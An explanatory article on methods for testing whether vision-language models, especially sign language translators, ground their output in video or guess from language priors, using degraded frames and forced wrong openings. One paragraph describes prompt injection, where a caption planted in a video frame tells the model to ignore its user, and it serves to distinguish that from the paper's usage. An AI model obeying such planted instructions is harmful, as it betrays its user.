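# Degraded video and forced wrong openings as tests of whether a vision-language model looks or guesses

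## What does it mean for a language prior to drive the answer?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in an image or a video, usually with a written prompt, and produces text, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a translation of signing. The text can be fluent and plausible yet have little to do with the picture, because the part of the network that writes it has learned from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Reading the output rarely reveals whether a particular word came from the visual input or from these learned patterns. One way researchers test for this is to damage the visual input, by adding noise, lowering the frame rate or deleting frames, and measure how the text changes. Another is to force the model to begin its answer with wrong words and check whether the rest of the answer still follows the video. Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury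 and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods in *Grounding or Guessing?*, a study of sign language translation, which turns signed video into written text.

### One token at a time

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into three parts: a visual encoder that turns pixels into a list of vectors, a language model that writes the text, and a fusion mechanism that makes the vectors available to the language model as it writes. In one common design, the encoder cuts the image into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and computes one vector, called a visual token, for each. Video adds frames, and so more visual input, but the language model writes the same way.

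The text grows by one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If v stands for the visual tokens, q for the prompt and t₁, t₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

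p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, q)

Every factor after the first depends on the visual input v, the prompt and the words already written. The formula doesn't specify how much each of these affects the probabilities. A network whose probabilities barely changed with v would still satisfy it and write good sentences. An early mistake also matters more than a late one, because each token becomes context for all later tokens.

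Models of late 2025 could describe in detail images they had not been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images in 20 subject categories without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any visual input. This accuracy reflects the benchmarks as much as the models, because many of the questions can be answered without the image. A model that guesses well without an image may also still use the image when it has one. But neither a confident description nor a correct answer proves that a model used the image.

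### Prior, evidence and grounding

The language prior is what the model would find likely from text alone. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, attribute its strength to the language model having been trained on far more text, and more varied text, than the image-text pairs used to train the combined system. In their example, a model is shown a green banana, asked what colour it is, and answers "yellow".

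Sign languages lack many of the articles and prepositions that German or English requires, so a translator has to supply them from knowledge of the written language. Relying on a language prior is therefore not in itself a defect. Researchers can't read the prior off the network as a single number, so they usually approximate it by removing the picture and running the model on the text. The result depends on how they do this. Asadi and colleagues got markedly lower accuracy when they told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they prompted it as if the image were there.

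Visual evidence is the information in the image or video that bears on what the model should write. A generated word is grounded if it depends on that evidence, whether or not it is correct. When a model misreads a blurred sign, the wrong word it writes is still grounded, unlike a correct word it guessed without using the image.

Hallucination, by contrast, is generated content that the visual input does not support. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that the image rules out from objects whose presence nobody could verify from the image. A strong language prior can produce either kind, but so can poor visual perception, and much of the difficulty in this field is telling these causes apart.

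### Rain or snow

Sign language translation is a demanding case because the video is the source text. Readers can check an invented detail in an ordinary caption against the picture, but in sign language translation, as Hamidullah and colleagues point out, a hallucination is a translation error. The standard German dataset, PHOENIX-2014T, also makes guessing easy because it consists mainly of weather forecasts, as *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) notes among its own limitations.

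Suppose a model has written "in the north there will be" and the next word is either "rain" or "snow". From the text alone, rain is four times as likely as snow, but the signer signs "snow". An ideal reader combines the two sources by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds from the text by the factor by which the video favours one word over the other. If a clear video favours snow by 50 to 1, the odds of snow to rain are 1/4 × 50, or 12.5 to 1, and snow gets a probability of about 93%. If noise and missing frames reduce that factor to 2 to 1, the odds are 1/4 × 2, or 1 to 2, and snow gets about 33%.

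| Video | How far the video favours snow | Odds of snow to rain | Probability of snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Damaged | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Clear | 50 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | 93% |

The ideal reader writes "rain" from the damaged video. That is the right choice even though the word is wrong, because the text is the better guide when the visual evidence for snow is weaker than 4 to 1. So it is reasonable for a model to fall back on its prior when the picture is poor. Language-prior dominance means that the output follows the prior despite clear visual evidence against it. For example, a model that gave snow only 25% after the clear video would be treating evidence of 50 to 1 as if it were about 1.3 to 1.

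In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of birds with three legs, kept only those in which a person could clearly see all three, and asked five models from 2025 to count the legs. The models were right about 1% of the time and usually answered "two", although they counted correctly in the unaltered pictures.

However, evidence that is clear to a person may not be clear to the model. The encoder could have lost the third leg before the image reached the language model. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, tried to separate this kind of loss from cases where the language model ignores what the encoder passes on. They gave models a sentence with a gap, "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a photograph in which the women play soccer while some men play volleyball. To measure the prior, they took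 the text-only probabilities of the model's wrong guess and the correct word, and divided the first by the sum of both; for rain and snow this would be 0.8. In cases where the model kept its wrong guess after seeing the image, four models still confirmed 64% to 93% of the time that soccer was being played somewhere in the picture. They correctly rejected false pairings, such as women with volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time.

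Fang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models detected the right thing but the prior overrode it. That is plausible but not established. The right answer was always "yes" for their questions about what is present and always "no" for their questions about false pairings, so a bias towards "yes" alone would produce a similar pattern.

### Two scores: CHAIR and BLEU

The tests need some way to count errors. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two versions:

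- per instance: hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- per sentence: sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

One caption reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is invented, so the per-instance score is 0.33 and the per-sentence score is 1. The original metric covers only 80 types of object and does not measure other errors, such as wrong colours or actions.

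Sign language translation has no list of objects to check the output against, so Hamidullah and colleagues count content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, numbers) instead. They treat a word as hallucinated if the human reference translation does not contain it or if the output repeats it too often. This changes what the score measures, because a good synonym that the reference translator didn't use counts against the model.

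*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced BLEU, a machine translation metric that rewards wording shared with a reference translation. It calculates what fraction of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference, combines the fractions, and lowers the score of output that is too short. BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words, while BLEU-1 uses only single words.

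The two scores can differ sharply on the same mistake. If the reference is "snow in the north" and the model writes "rain in the north", three of the four words match, as do two of the three neighbouring word pairs. But the forecast is wrong, and because one of the two content words is incorrect, the adapted CHAIR score is 0.5.

Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond BLEU* that function words such as articles and prepositions, which a language prior supplies best, accounted for 37% of the BLEU-4 score across six translation systems and two datasets. When the researchers replaced the visual signal with noise, the systems still produced 69% to 78% of the function words they normally got right, but only 7% to 16% of the content words. BLEU-4 fell almost to zero under pure noise, so it reflects a total loss of the video, but it is poor at distinguishing a system that reads the signing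 fairly well from one that reads a little of it and guesses the rest.

### Change one source, hold the other fixed

The model's next word depends on the visual input and on text, and an experimenter controls both. The tests change one, hold the other fixed and record the effect on the output.

In the rain and snow example, damaging the video while keeping the prompt and earlier words the same should lower the ideal reader's probability of snow from 93% to 33%. A model that ignores the video gives snow 20% both times. A forced wrong opening changes the text and leaves the video clear. If the false first words raise the text-only odds of rain from 4:1 to 25:1, a reader who weighs the clear video properly still gives snow 67%, while one who goes by the text lowers it from 20% to 4%.

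*Seeing is Believing* (2026) builds a benchmark on a simple version of this comparison. It asks a model the same question twice, first without the image and then with it, keeps only the questions the model got wrong the first time, and counts how often the model repeats its wrong answer after seeing the image. Because the wrong answer is the model's own, nobody has to assume in advance what its prior is. Excluding the questions it first got right matters because repeating a correct answer doesn't show whether the answer came from the prior or the image.

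### Where the idea came from

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how much of the main dataset a program could answer without looking at the photographs. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions could see the photographs and mostly asked about things that were there.

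To correct this, they kept each question and changed the image. Workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one in which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions; in one case, they could not find a banana that wasn't yellow. A model that read only the questions scored 48% on the original data and 41% on the balanced set. The best model of the time that also used the images fell by a similar amount, from 60% to 54%, which fits the view that it too had been getting some answers right from the question alone.

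Later researchers used image generators to make the missing pictures. In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) paired each of 300 questions with one picture that fits expectations and two that defy them, such as a ring-shaped soccer ball. People were correct 98% of the time, and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was correct 66% of the time.

Damaging the input on purpose comes from separate work on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture and write no text. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity each. They defined corruption robustness as average accuracy on the damaged images. For slight changes, they added a second measure, the probability that the label stays the same.

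A classifier that gave every picture the same label would score perfectly on the second measure and very badly on the first, so the two together expose a classifier that ignores the pictures. Accuracy is a weaker safeguard with a vision-language model, which can ignore the video and still be right quite often, because the likely answer is frequently the true one in weather forecasts and in questions about sport.

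## What do noise, a lower frame rate and dropped frames take away from the model?

In the rain and snow example, damage to the video reduced the evidence for snow from 50:1 to 2:1. In a real test, the experimenter chooses how much noise to add or how many frames to delete. Those amounts alone don't determine how much evidence for a particular word is lost, because that also depends on where in the video the evidence is.

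### Noise before and after the encoder

To add noise of adjustable strength, experimenters mix each image with a random one:

I′ = (1 − p)I + pN

Here, I is the original image, N is an image of the same size made of random pixel values, and p runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (pure noise). *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) used this formula with p at 0.5 and 0.75, under the name "blur". Ordinary blur instead averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail but adds nothing random.

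Raising p in the formula weakens the picture and strengthens the noise at the same time, so equal increases in p do not cause equal damage. If a finger differs from the background by 60 levels of brightness, and the noise in N typically varies by 60 levels too, then at p = 0.2 the difference shrinks to 48 and the noise varies by 12, a ratio of 4 to 1. At p = 0.4 the ratio is 36 to 24, or 1.5 to 1, and at p = 0.75 it is 15 to 45, or 1 to 3.

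Noise obscures fine detail most. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over n pixels makes it √n times weaker, or 16 times weaker for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A network may therefore still locate an arm in noise that hides the fingers, which matters because handshape can distinguish one sign from another. In video, combining frames can also reduce the noise. If the noise changes with every frame, averaging across frames brings out a hand that stays still. If the noise is the same in every frame, subtracting one frame from the next cancels it and leaves the movement. A given model may do neither, but the same p can remove less from a video than from a photograph.

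A black mask deletes everything in one part of the picture and leaves the rest intact. Lan and colleagues blacked out 50% or 75% of the image area. Ranum and colleagues masked only the signer's hands or face. They noticed that a mask cut to the outline of a hand may still reveal the handshape, so they repeated the test with rectangles, and the systems lost roughly ten more percentage points of their original score.

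All of these operations change the pixels, so the visual encoder processes a damaged picture. Experimenters can also leave the video clean and add noise to the features, the vectors that the encoder passes on. Hamidullah and colleagues did this with CSL-Daily, a dataset of Chinese Sign Language, at strengths from 0 to 0.40. With pixel noise, the encoder may filter out some of the damage, or it may turn a slightly noisy hand into the features of a different sign. In the second case, a wrong translation stems from the encoder and not from the language prior. Feature noise is added after the encoder, so it directly damages what the language model receives. But nobody can look at a list of noisy vectors and judge whether the sign is still readable.

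Ranum and colleagues used both methods at full strength. In five systems, they replaced the features with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the originals. They couldn't access the features in the sixth system, so they replaced the pixels instead. They warn that these are different operations, but the results were close. On PHOENIX-2014T, pixel noise left 4% of the original BLEU-4 score, and feature noise left 1% to 5%. Pure noise lets no evidence through with either method, so this agreement doesn't carry over to p = 0.2, where an encoder can still filter or distort the picture.

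Deleting visual tokens after the encoder may remove a smaller share of the information than of the tokens. Lan and colleagues deleted up to 75% of the tokens at random, but point out that the encoder may already have spread information from each patch across the others.

### The same number of frames, different losses

A realistic length for a sign is 0.4 seconds, or 10 frames of video at 25 frames per second. *BSL-1K* (2020), a paper on recognising British Sign Language, gives a length of roughly 13 frames at that rate for signs within continuous signing. The clips of single American signs in *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition* averaged 8 frames at 30 frames per second.

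Reducing the frame rate to 5 frames per second means keeping every fifth frame. Exactly 2 frames of the sign remain, whichever frame the counting starts from, and the movement between them is lost. A hand that swings back and forth five times a second would be in the same place in every remaining frame and appear to stand still. In general, video at f frames per second can capture only movements that repeat fewer than f/2 times a second, so the limit here is 2.5 times a second.

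Random frame dropping deletes each frame independently with a fixed probability. At 80%, it also leaves 2 of the 10 frames on average, but it leaves exactly 2 only 30% of the time. Three or more frames survive in 32% of cases, and a single frame survives in 27%. In about 11% of cases (0.8¹⁰), no frames survive and the sign disappears completely.

The chance of losing at least one sign grows with the number of signs in a sentence. A PHOENIX-2014T test sentence has between six and seven signs on average, going by the counts that Ranum and colleagues give. If a sentence has seven signs of 10 frames each, the probability that at least one vanishes is 1 − 0.893⁷, or about 55%. A lower frame rate that keeps the same number of frames erases none of them, so it is not equivalent to dropping frames as a test.

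Hamidullah and colleagues dropped between 1% and 40% of the frames in PHOENIX-2014T. At 40%, a 10-frame sign keeps 6 frames on average and loses all 10 about once in 10,000 cases (0.4¹⁰). Because even this setting almost never removes a whole sign, the translation could change only slightly even if the model relies closely on the signing. They also list a lower frame rate among their stress tests, but report results only for noise and dropped frames.

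Cutting out a continuous block has the opposite effect. Seven signs of 10 frames each make 70 frames, and keeping 20% of them in one run leaves 14. Those frames keep all their movement but hold at most one complete sign and parts of its neighbours, so at least four signs disappear. For 300 questions, *Moment-Video* (2026) marked the frames showing the event on which the answer depended and removed them.

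Shuffling changes only the order of the frames. The handshapes remain, but the direction of each movement and the sequence of the signs are lost. A viewer can still tell whether an event appears, but counting repetitions depends on order, because the viewer has to tell one occurrence from the next. The three models in *Moment-Video* lost less accuracy from shuffling than from losing the critical frames. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination in video models, measures the effect of shuffling and reversal only on questions whose answers depend on order.

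Signing depends on order. In *Prediction underlying comprehension of human motion*, Deaf participants rated the acceptability of sentences in Austrian Sign Language at 5.8 out of 7 when the video ran forwards and 1.7 when it ran backwards. Reversing a video is a milder change than shuffling it, because neighbouring frames stay next to each other.

| Operation | What remains of a 10-frame sign | Main loss |
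|---|---|---|
| Frame rate reduced from 25 to 5 per second | Exactly 2 frames, 0.2 seconds apart | Movement between the frames |
| Random dropping of 80% | 2 frames on average, none in 11% of cases | Movement, and sometimes the whole sign |
| Removal of 80% as one block | For most signs nothing, for two or three all or part | Whole signs |
| Shuffling | All 10 frames, scattered through the sentence | Direction and sequence |

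When frames are deleted, the experimenter can close the gaps or fill them by repeating the last surviving frame. Closing the gaps speeds up the signing, so a sentence with 20% of its frames left runs at five times its normal speed. In *Effects of Rate of Presentation on the Reception of American Sign Language*, 14 deaf native signers watched signing at up to six times normal speed, and their comprehension broke down at about 2.5 to 3 times. Repeating frames keeps the timing but makes the movement jerky.

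Deleting frames also changes how many the model receives, which can itself affect the output. *VideoSTF* (2026), a study of video models that get stuck repeating themselves, found that the rate of repetition varied with the number of frames, so it added control videos with matching frame counts.

### When the damage never reaches the model

Many video models process only a sample of the frames. Some take a fixed number, however long the video is. *INFACT* used 8, 16, 24 or 32 frames, and *VideoSTF* ran LLaVA-Video with 32. Others take a fixed number per second. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) tested eight models from three generations of the Qwen family at 0.5, 1 and 2 frames per second, with further runs at up to 24 for five models.

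Sign language translation needs denser sampling. For German weather forecasts, the system in *From Clips to Streams* (2026) uses the signer's body positions at 12.5 frames per second, half the rate of the original video, which gives it 187 frames in a 15-second window. In *Towards Compact Sign Language Translation* (2026), going from 24 to 12 frames per second lowered BLEU-4 only from 10.06 to 9.53 and cut the computation in the encoder's attention by about 75%. The translation model in *FEA-SLT* (2026), which uses single frames for the signer's facial expressions, scored higher with every eighth frame than with every second or fourth.

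Because of this sampling, an experimenter can damage the video file with little or no effect on what the model receives. Suppose a model takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video of 1,500 frames, or one in every 47. If the experimenter deletes a particular stretch of 10 frames, there is only a 21% chance (10 in 47) that the model would have received any of them. If the experimenter instead deletes 20% of all frames at random, the model takes its 32 frames from the remaining 1,200. It receives as many frames as before, from almost the same moments, so an unchanged answer shows only that the damage never reached the model.

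The same can happen with a fixed sampling rate. A model that takes 2 frames per second gets practically the same input from a video at 25 frames per second as from a copy at 5. (It gets at most one frame of a sign that lasts 0.4 seconds, and 20% of the time it gets none.) Lowering the German videos from 25 to 12.5 frames per second may also take nothing away from the system in *From Clips to Streams*, which already skips every other frame.

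The remedy is to damage the frames after the model's sampling step. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) sampled frames evenly from 200 videos, then dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2. If a model's software does its own sampling, the experimenter can record which frames enter the encoder.

### Blank and mismatched videos

The most degraded input on each scale contains no usable evidence. The score on that input is the baseline for judging all the others, and it is seldom zero. The ten models in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) answered 83% to 98% of the answerable questions correctly with the video, and 24% to 42% without it.

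Experimenters can remove the evidence in several ways, which are not equivalent. A black video still gives the model something to describe, and "a dark screen" would be a correct description. Hamidullah and colleagues instead disabled the cross-attention, through which the language model receives the encoder's output, so it received nothing from the video.

A mismatched video is another kind of counterfactual input, one that gives clear evidence for the wrong sentence. A model that relies on the video should translate the wrong video, while a model that relies on its language prior should write much the same as before. Hamidullah and colleagues created mismatches by swapping videos among the sentences they processed together. This works less well in a dataset of weather forecasts, because both videos may mention rain, and then the swap creates no mismatch for that word.

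The answer options matter too. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) includes a human comparison in which five people answered multiple-choice questions about blank and unrelated videos, with "cannot determine" among the options. They were right 100% of the time for blank videos and 96% for unrelated ones. Without the "cannot determine" option, even a careful viewer would have had to guess.

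### Damage to compressed files

Adding noise and deleting frames are simplified versions of what a bad connection does to video, which is to damage the compressed file. MJPEG, an older format, compresses every frame separately, so a damaged byte can spoil one frame. H.264 is more efficient because it stores many frames as changes to other frames, but this means an error can spread to all the frames that build on the damaged one.

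Huang, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Towards Bitstream-corrupted Harsh Visual Understanding*, simulated such damage in both formats. They divided each file into segments of 128 to 512 bytes, selected some at random, and flipped bits or deleted bytes within them. In the light setting, they selected 5% of the segments and damaged 15% of the bytes in each, or 0.75% of the file. In the heavy setting, they selected 15% and damaged 35%, or about 5% of the file. Across five captioning models, BLEU-1 was 0.12 to 0.17 for damaged H.264 video and 0.18 to 0.32 for damaged MJPEG. The spread of errors between frames would explain this gap, but H.264 also compresses video more tightly, so the same percentage of bytes carries more of the content.

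The damage appears as blocks, changed colours and missing parts of the picture, rather than as even grain. In severe cases an ordinary decoder rejects the file, so the model would be tested with no video. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues used a more tolerant decoder that recovers whatever frames or regions it can.

### How strong should the damage be?

Results from a single level of damage are hard to interpret, because an unchanged answer may mean the damage was too weak, and a wrong answer may mean nothing readable was left. Researchers therefore test several levels of increasing damage. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, and damaged one of the two at four levels, from clean to heavy. For images, they combined blur with pixel noise. They fixed the random numbers in advance so that every model received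 the same damaged inputs.

Levels of different kinds of damage have no common unit. Lan and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-VL-32B whether particular objects were in a picture. It was right 81% of the time with 75% of the picture blacked out, but only 60% of the time with noise at p = 0.75. Ghosh and colleagues measured severity by giving each model only the damaged source and calculating what share of its accuracy it lost. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, is a loss of 25%. They could then compare how far a model's preference shifted for the same loss of accuracy.

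This puts different kinds of damage on one scale, but the scale differs for each model. A model with a weak encoder may lose 25% of its accuracy at a level of damage where people lose none. A test for language-prior dominance therefore needs an independent check that the evidence is still clear, and the natural check is whether people can still do the task.

*Visually challenging conditions on sign language intelligibility show behavioural analogies* reports how well people understood isolated signs at several levels of background noise. The researchers fitted a psychometric function, a curve that relates the share of correct answers to the noise level, and found the 50% point close to the middle level. The curve levelled off at about 70%, so a model's score is more fairly compared with human scores on the same material than with a perfect score.

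Frame rate has a rough threshold as well. In *Evaluating intelligibility and battery drain of mobile sign language video*, people rated signing at 1, 5, 10 and 15 frames per second, and did not find it more intelligible above 10. In *Analyzing the intelligibility of real time mobile sign language*, pairs of fluent signers held live conversations over a smartphone app, and the researchers concluded that 10 frames per second was enough, although an official recommendation was 25. The 5 frames per second in the worked example may therefore be too few for people, while dropping 40% of the frames from a video at 25 frames per second still leaves an average of 15. However, both studies concern conversation, which is easier to follow than a forecast is to translate in full detail, because the partners can ask each other to repeat something.

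People and models can also respond differently to the same degradation. The videos in *Time Blindness* (2025) carry their content only in changes over time. As the frame rate dropped from 30 to 1 frame per second, three people got gradually worse, while four models scored 0% at every rate. The models' constant scores don't show robustness, because a score that is already zero on the clean video can't fall any further.

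The damage must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, moved, resized and rotated objects in existing test images only where the right answer stayed the same. If dropping random frames from a sign-language forecast removes the sign for "not", a translation without "not" matches the damaged video but is wrong according to the reference translation.

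A human check for a video model should therefore show people the frames that enter the encoder, at the same speed and in the same order. People who watch the damaged file at 25 frames per second may easily read a sign that appears in none of the model's 32 frames. If the damage is random, each video also needs more than one draw, because when 80% of frames are dropped, the same sign can appear in five of the remaining frames in one draw and in none in the next.

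## How does forcing a wrong opening test the model?

A forced wrong opening leaves the video clean, so damage to the picture cannot explain a wrong word that follows it.

### The procedure

1. Choose an opening, convert it into tokens f₁, …, fₖ, and place them at the start of the answer as if the model had written them.
2. Let the model continue. It computes the next token from p(tₖ₊₁ | f₁, …, fₖ, v, q), and nothing in this formula marks the forced tokens as foreign.
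3. Set the opening aside and judge only what follows.

The opening should end between words, because one that stops at "sno" leaves little choice but "w".

The result can depend on how the words after the forced opening are chosen. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and ranks them by the product of their token probabilities. Suppose the first word after the opening is either "rain", with a probability of 0.6, or "snow", with 0.4, and the most probable word after that has a probability of 0.3 following "rain" and 0.9 following "snow". Greedy search picks "rain". Beam search ranks "snow" higher, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is more than 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search can just as easily rank a stock phrase above the right word, so it is worth running both methods, as Hamidullah and colleagues did. Neither method can discard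 the opening, because every candidate starts with it.

The forced words change the language prior for the next word, but not the visual evidence. In the rain and snow example, the false opening raised the text-only odds of rain from 4:1 to 25:1, a factor of 6.25, so the ideal reader's odds of snow fell by the same factor, from 12.5:1 to 2:1. A lower probability for the right word is therefore not a sign of a fault. The ideal reader still writes "snow" as long as the text-only odds of rain stay below 50:1, the strength of the video evidence. If the opening pushed them to 100:1, the ideal reader would write "rain", giving it a probability of 67%.

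Experimenters need to know how strongly an opening favours the wrong word. They can estimate this by running the model on the same opening without the video. Running it with the video but no forced opening shows which mistakes the model makes anyway.

Errors after a forced opening are harder to interpret in translation. A translator who has written "in the north" moves on to the next sign, but a forced phrase that matches no sign leaves it unclear which part of the video to translate next, and a model may go wrong for that reason.

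### False questions, forced openings and prompt injection

False text can also appear elsewhere, such as in the prompt q, but that makes a different test. If a user asks, "Why will it rain in the north?" when the signer has signed "snow", the model can answer that the forecast is for snow. After a forced opening, the false words are part of the model's own answer, so it can correct them only by contradicting itself.

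Hamidullah and colleagues call their forced openings "prompt injection", but in computer security that term means hiding untrusted instructions in data that a model processes. For example, an attacker could put a caption into a video frame telling the model to ignore its user and forecast sunshine, and the model might obey. A forced opening such as "during the day" contains no instruction, and the person who supplies it already controls the model. Because of the shared name, readers could easily mistake the paper's results for evidence about security.

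### Kinds of opening

The mildest opening is a harmless phrase that doesn't fit. For their German weather forecasts, Hamidullah and colleagues used "am tag" ("during the day") and "ab den" ("from the"). These leave most of the forecast open, so the model can still get the weather right. But "ab den" needs a plural noun after it, such as "morgenstunden" ("morning hours"), so the model has to add something like a time of day or write an ungrammatical sentence. If the signer gave no time, the model has to invent one just to keep the sentence grammatical.

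An opening that directly contradicts the video, such as "In the north it will stay dry" when the forecast is for snow there, creates the sharpest conflict between the two. It also determines much of what can sensibly come next.

A random opening can be the beginning of an unrelated sentence or a string of scrambled words. The unrelated sentence is fluent, so the model can use its language prior to continue it. After scrambled words, which are not fluent, the model may fail because the text is unlike its training data rather than because it relies on plausible wording instead of visual evidence.

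For the last kind of wrong opening, the experimenter runs the model without the video, picks its most probable opening that is false for this video, and forces that opening when running the model with the video. This matches the opening to each model's prior, whereas a fixed phrase may be probable for one model and improbable for another. However, different models then continue different texts, which makes their error rates harder to compare. *Seeing is Believing* also collects a model's own wrong answers, but asks the question again without forcing them.

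### A precedent in machine translation

Ordinary machine translation has the same structure, with a source sentence in place of the video. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) gave an English–French model the beginnings of three kinds of French sentence: the reference translation, the model's own translation, and the translation of some other sentence. They measured how much of the next prediction came from the English source and how much from the French words before it.

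Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes the score of the most probable next token and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit holds 0.4 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.3 and 0.1. Because the total stays constant, the shares of all source tokens and all earlier target tokens add up to 1:

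R(source) + R(earlier target tokens) = 1

The source's share normally declines as a translation gets longer, so Voita and colleagues compared the same positions across 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. With unrelated openings, the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the opening was a single token. The remaining influence was spread widely over the source rather than concentrated on a few relevant words. The model used the source more when continuing its own translations than when continuing the reference.

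Voita and colleagues describe the state after an unrelated opening as a "hallucination mode". Earlier findings had conflicted, with some researchers reporting that translation models can slip into ignoring the source and others finding that a language model recovers from distorted text. The new measurements only partly support the first view. They cover the prediction directly after an unrelated opening of each length and don't show whether a model would recover if it kept writing. A share of influence also doesn't measure correctness, since a model can rely heavily on the source and misread it. The method included only positive contributions, so it left out source words that counted against a prediction.

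The likely cause is exposure bias. During standard training, the earlier words are always those of a correct translation, so the model gets no practice with wrong ones. Voita and colleagues compared two kinds of training that change this:

- **Minimum risk training** scores whole translations that the model produces, so the model also learns from its own mistakes.
- **Target-side word dropout** replaces some words of the correct translation, here 10%, with random ones.

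Both raised the source's share after unrelated openings, and minimum risk training raised it more. Replacing words in the source sentence lowered it. In a separate comparison with training sets of 1 to 30 million sentence pairs, models trained on more data generally relied more on the source. A weak response to the source after a wrong opening therefore comes partly from how the model was trained, and different training can strengthen that response.

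Later work used both the measure and the test. *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) used relevance propagation to measure source and target contributions in unsupervised systems, which learn without pairs of translated sentences. Hamidullah and colleagues forced wrong openings on systems that translate sign language videos, but evaluated the output text rather than the source and target contributions.

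### Scoring what follows

Suppose the correct translation is "Tomorrow heavy snow falls in the north, with strong wind on the coast", which has eight content words: tomorrow, heavy, snow, falls, north, strong, wind and coast. The experimenter forces the model to begin with "Today" instead. Even if the model translates the rest perfectly, one content word in eight is wrong, so the adapted CHAIR score for the whole sentence is 12.5%.

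| Output | Errors in the whole sentence | Errors after the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Forced "Today", everything else correct | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Forced "Today", then "light rain" for "heavy snow" | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| No forced opening, "light" for "heavy" | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

A perfect continuation of a forced wrong opening gets the same whole-sentence score as an ordinary translation with one mistake. Scoring only the words after the opening distinguishes the two. It also shows how much harm the opening did. If the same model gets one of seven later words wrong without the forced opening and two wrong with it, the opening raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points.

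The part of the whole-sentence score that comes from the forced opening, rather than from the model's own words, also varies with the length of the output and the choice of opening. If a model adds only three content words after "Today", the forced word makes up a quarter of the content words, so a terse model looks worse than a wordy one. CHAIR ignores "Ab den" because it is only a preposition and an article, but "Am tag" contains the noun "Tag", which counts as an error if it is missing from the reference and isn't on the list of excluded common words.

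Excluding the forced opening from the score takes some care. The adapted CHAIR score penalizes repeated words. If the opening is "In the north rain falls" and the model starts afresh with "in the north snow falls", scoring the whole sentence counts the second "north" as an error, although it belongs to the correction. Comparing only the continuation with the full reference avoids this. With BLEU, removing the opening can trigger the penalty for short output, so the comparison translation's opening should be removed too.

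Hamidullah and colleagues also label each output as "fooled" or not, according to whether the model followed the opening instead of the visual evidence. This label can reflect differences in meaning that word counts miss. But an output with one wrong word gets the same label as a wholly invented forecast, and the label depends on a judgment about what counts as following the opening.

### Should a model respect its opening?

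The main objection to the test is that it penalizes language models for a skill they learn in training, continuing text coherently. After "In the north it will stay dry", a sentence about heavy snow in the north is a bad continuation, however clear the signing is. A human interpreter who had to finish that sentence would also struggle.

The test concerns later words that the forced opening doesn't determine. For example, "during the day" is compatible with rain, snow or sunshine. If the model writes "snow" without that opening and "rain" with it, the need to stay consistent with the opening doesn't explain the change.

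We can check whether the opening is neutral by running the model without the video. Suppose the text-only odds of rain to snow are 4:1 both with and without "during the day". With the video, the model gives snow 93% without the phrase and 33% with it. Since the text-only odds are the same, the phrase must have weakened the effect of the video, from a factor of 50 to a factor of 2. This would be the visual counterpart of the drop that Voita and colleagues measured. If the phrase had instead raised the text-only odds to 100:1, the ideal reader would also fall to 33%.

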